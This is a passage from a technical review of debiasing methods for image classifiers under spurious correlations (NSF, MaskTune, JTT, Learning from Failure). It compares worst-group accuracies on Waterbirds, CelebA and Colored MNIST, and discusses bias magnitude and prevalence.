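Suppose the colour feature is 2 for colour photographs and −2 for greyscale ones, and the shape feature is 1 for horses and −1 for deer. With 95% skew, the average horse is at (1.8, 1) and the average deer is at (−1.8, −1). A greyscale horse at (−2, 1) is closer to the average deer, so NSF puts it in the second group. The average for horses, with both groups weighted equally, is then (0, 1), so the multiplier for colour falls to 0 and the one for shape stays at 1.

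On Waterbirds, the ablation gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Change to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 72.60% |
| Suppression only | 87.85% |
| Rebalancing only | 86.92% |
| Both | 91.43% |

Suppression and rebalancing work about equally well alone, and combining them adds about 4 points. The choice of features also matters, since discarding those with the lowest multipliers worked better than discarding the same number at random. This supports feature suppression in general, though NSF finds the features from class averages rather than a discriminator's gradients.

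The method needs a strong shortcut. With 60% skew in the same example, the average horse would be at (0.4, 1), so the greyscale horse would be closer to it than to the average deer. NSF would no longer flag that horse as unusual. *Let Samples Speak* acknowledges that weaker biases may limit the method.

### Bias labels hidden in the validation set

NSF doesn't use bias labels directly, but it learns its multipliers from the validation set, and the Waterbirds validation set was built using bias labels. *SAGE* (2026) reports that this set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. Background is therefore unrelated to species here, unlike in the training set.

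When Asaad and colleagues tuned GERNE without bias labels, they chose settings by the accuracy of the worst class instead of the worst group. GERNE lost 0.3 points on Waterbirds but 12 on CelebA. The natural skew of CelebA's validation set helps explain the larger drop. It has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men, so high accuracy on blond women can hide failures on blond men.

Papers also disagree about what counts as using bias labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) and Vitry and colleagues class JTT as a method that relies on bias labels for validation. *Let Samples Speak* lists the same JTT scores, 86.7% and 81.1%, as obtained without any bias labels.

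### MaskTune without help from bias labels

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, tested what happens when tuning gets no such help. They chose each method's settings by average accuracy on validation data and, for Waterbirds, weighted the groups to restore the skew of the training set. They used a small network, ResNet-18, and 15% of CelebA's training images. MaskTune, which hides the image regions a trained network relied on, did poorly on most datasets:

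| Dataset | Ordinary training | MaskTune | Learning from Failure | JTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 35.7% | 51.1% | 44.5% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 34.8% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| Ten coloured digits, 98% skew | 47.0% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 57.2% |
| Odd or even coloured digits, 99% skew | 56.0% | 72.8% | 3.0% | 79.3% |
| Actions in unusual places | 29.6% | 17.6% | 29.6% | 31.0% |
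| 200 bird species, no known bias | 16.7% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 12.2% |

The figures are worst-group accuracy, except in the last two rows, which show worst-class accuracy. MaskTune's original results were 86.4% on a cleaned version of Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA.

Tuning explains part of the difference. A network that exploits the shortcut scores well on validation data with the same skew, so choosing settings by average accuracy favours biased networks. On Waterbirds, MaskTune had the highest average accuracy of all the methods, 98.15%, but the lowest worst-group accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure the resulting loss by dividing the best worst-group accuracy among the settings they tried by that of the setting they chose. For MaskTune the ratio was 1.53 on Waterbirds and 1.07 on CelebA, so even the best settings would have reached worst-group accuracies of only about 54% and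 40%.

The smaller training set and network may account for some of the remaining gap, but on CelebA ordinary training scored only 12 points below its figure in the MaskTune paper, while MaskTune scored 41 points below its own. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the masks removed relevant features on the ten coloured digits and the action photographs. In the digit images the colour is on the digit itself, so a mask over the colour also hides the shape. That can't be the whole explanation, because MaskTune helped on the odd-or-even task, which also uses coloured digits.

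These conditions are harsh for every method. Group DRO, with its training labels, reached only 68.5% on Waterbirds. Learning from Failure reached 51.1% in the re-test, while *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 79.1% for it on the same benchmark. The results show that one shouldn't expect MaskTune to match its original figures when the bias is unknown, which is the situation it is meant for, but they don't refute those figures.

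### Magnitude and prevalence of bias

All of these comparisons rely on a few datasets, most of which researchers heavily skewed on purpose. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that bias in real data is usually weaker and affects fewer examples, and they measure these two properties separately.

The magnitude of bias belongs to one value of the bias attribute, such as "colour". It is the divergence between the class frequencies in the whole dataset and those among examples with that value:

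magnitude(a) = KL(P(class), P(class | a))

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Prevalence is the share of all examples with a value whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

In the horse and deer photographs, the classes are split 50–50 overall and 95–5 among colour images, so colour has a magnitude of 0.83. Greyscale has the same magnitude, and every photograph is one or the other, so prevalence is 100%. If instead only 5% of the photographs contained a hurdle, and 95% of those showed horses, "hurdle" would also have a magnitude of 0.83. But "no hurdle" would have a magnitude of about 0.001, because horses and deer would be almost equally common in the remaining photographs, and prevalence would be 5%. Kuang and colleagues call the photographs without a hurdle bias-neutral, since they neither fit the shortcut nor contradict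 it.

They prove for two classes that bias can be strong for both values of an attribute only if the attribute is split in about the same proportions as the classes. For example, the absence of a hurdle could strongly indicate a deer only if hurdles were about as common as horses. With a threshold of 0.1, they find a prevalence of 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 15% for race in COMPAS, a dataset on predicted reoffending. Both are far below the 100% prevalence in the usual benchmarks, but a handful of datasets can't establish what is typical of real data.

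### Existing methods under milder bias

Kuang and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10 with different kinds of bias. The table shows average accuracy on balanced test data:

| Training | Digits, weak and rare bias | Digits, strong but rare | Digits, strong and everywhere | CIFAR-10, weak and rare | CIFAR-10, strong but rare | CIFAR-10, strong and everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
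| Ordinary | 91.7% | 89.8% | 53.4% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 35.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 69.7% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 55.4% | 54.1% | 39.0% |
| Feature swapping (Lee and colleagues) | 74.9% | 72.2% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 54.5% | 39.5% |
| Learning from Failure with shuffled patches | 91.1% | 89.1% | 68.0% | 62.7% | 63.0% | 41.5% |

Learning from Failure and feature swapping beat ordinary training only when the bias is strong and affects every image. In the other cases they do far worse. Kuang and colleagues also tested two further variants, which follow the same pattern. When the digits had no bias, Learning from Failure scored 70.2%, compared with 94.1% for ordinary training.

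They attribute this to the bias-neutral examples. If most photographs contain no hurdle, the biased model has to learn the animals' shapes to classify them, and its loss on them becomes low. Learning from Failure treats a low loss as a sign of the shortcut and gives those photographs little weight, so the final classifier learns little from most of the data that could help it recognize the animals.

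The remedy in the last row of the table is to cut the biased model's training images into patches and shuffle them. This destroys shapes but preserves colour, so the biased model can learn little except the shortcut. It requires knowing that the class depends on shape. Under milder bias, the remedy mostly prevents harm, but average accuracy stays slightly below that of ordinary training. The exception is conflicting digits under strong but rare bias, where accuracy rises from 85.2% with ordinary training to 90.6% with the remedy.

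The failure doesn't always occur on natural data. Kuang and colleagues found that JTT raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 45.6% to 73.1%, although average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 80.5%. But on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, JTT lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%.

The tests didn't include GBA, and the explanation doesn't directly apply to it because its discriminator has bias labels. With milder skew, recognising the animal would help the discriminator less, so the problem GBA was designed to solve would also be smaller. The closest evidence on a method with bias labels comes from domain-independent training. Wang and colleagues found that its advantage on CIFAR-10S grew with the skew. On CelebA, it improved results on 24 of 34 attributes, including every attribute where at least 80% of positive examples were of one gender.
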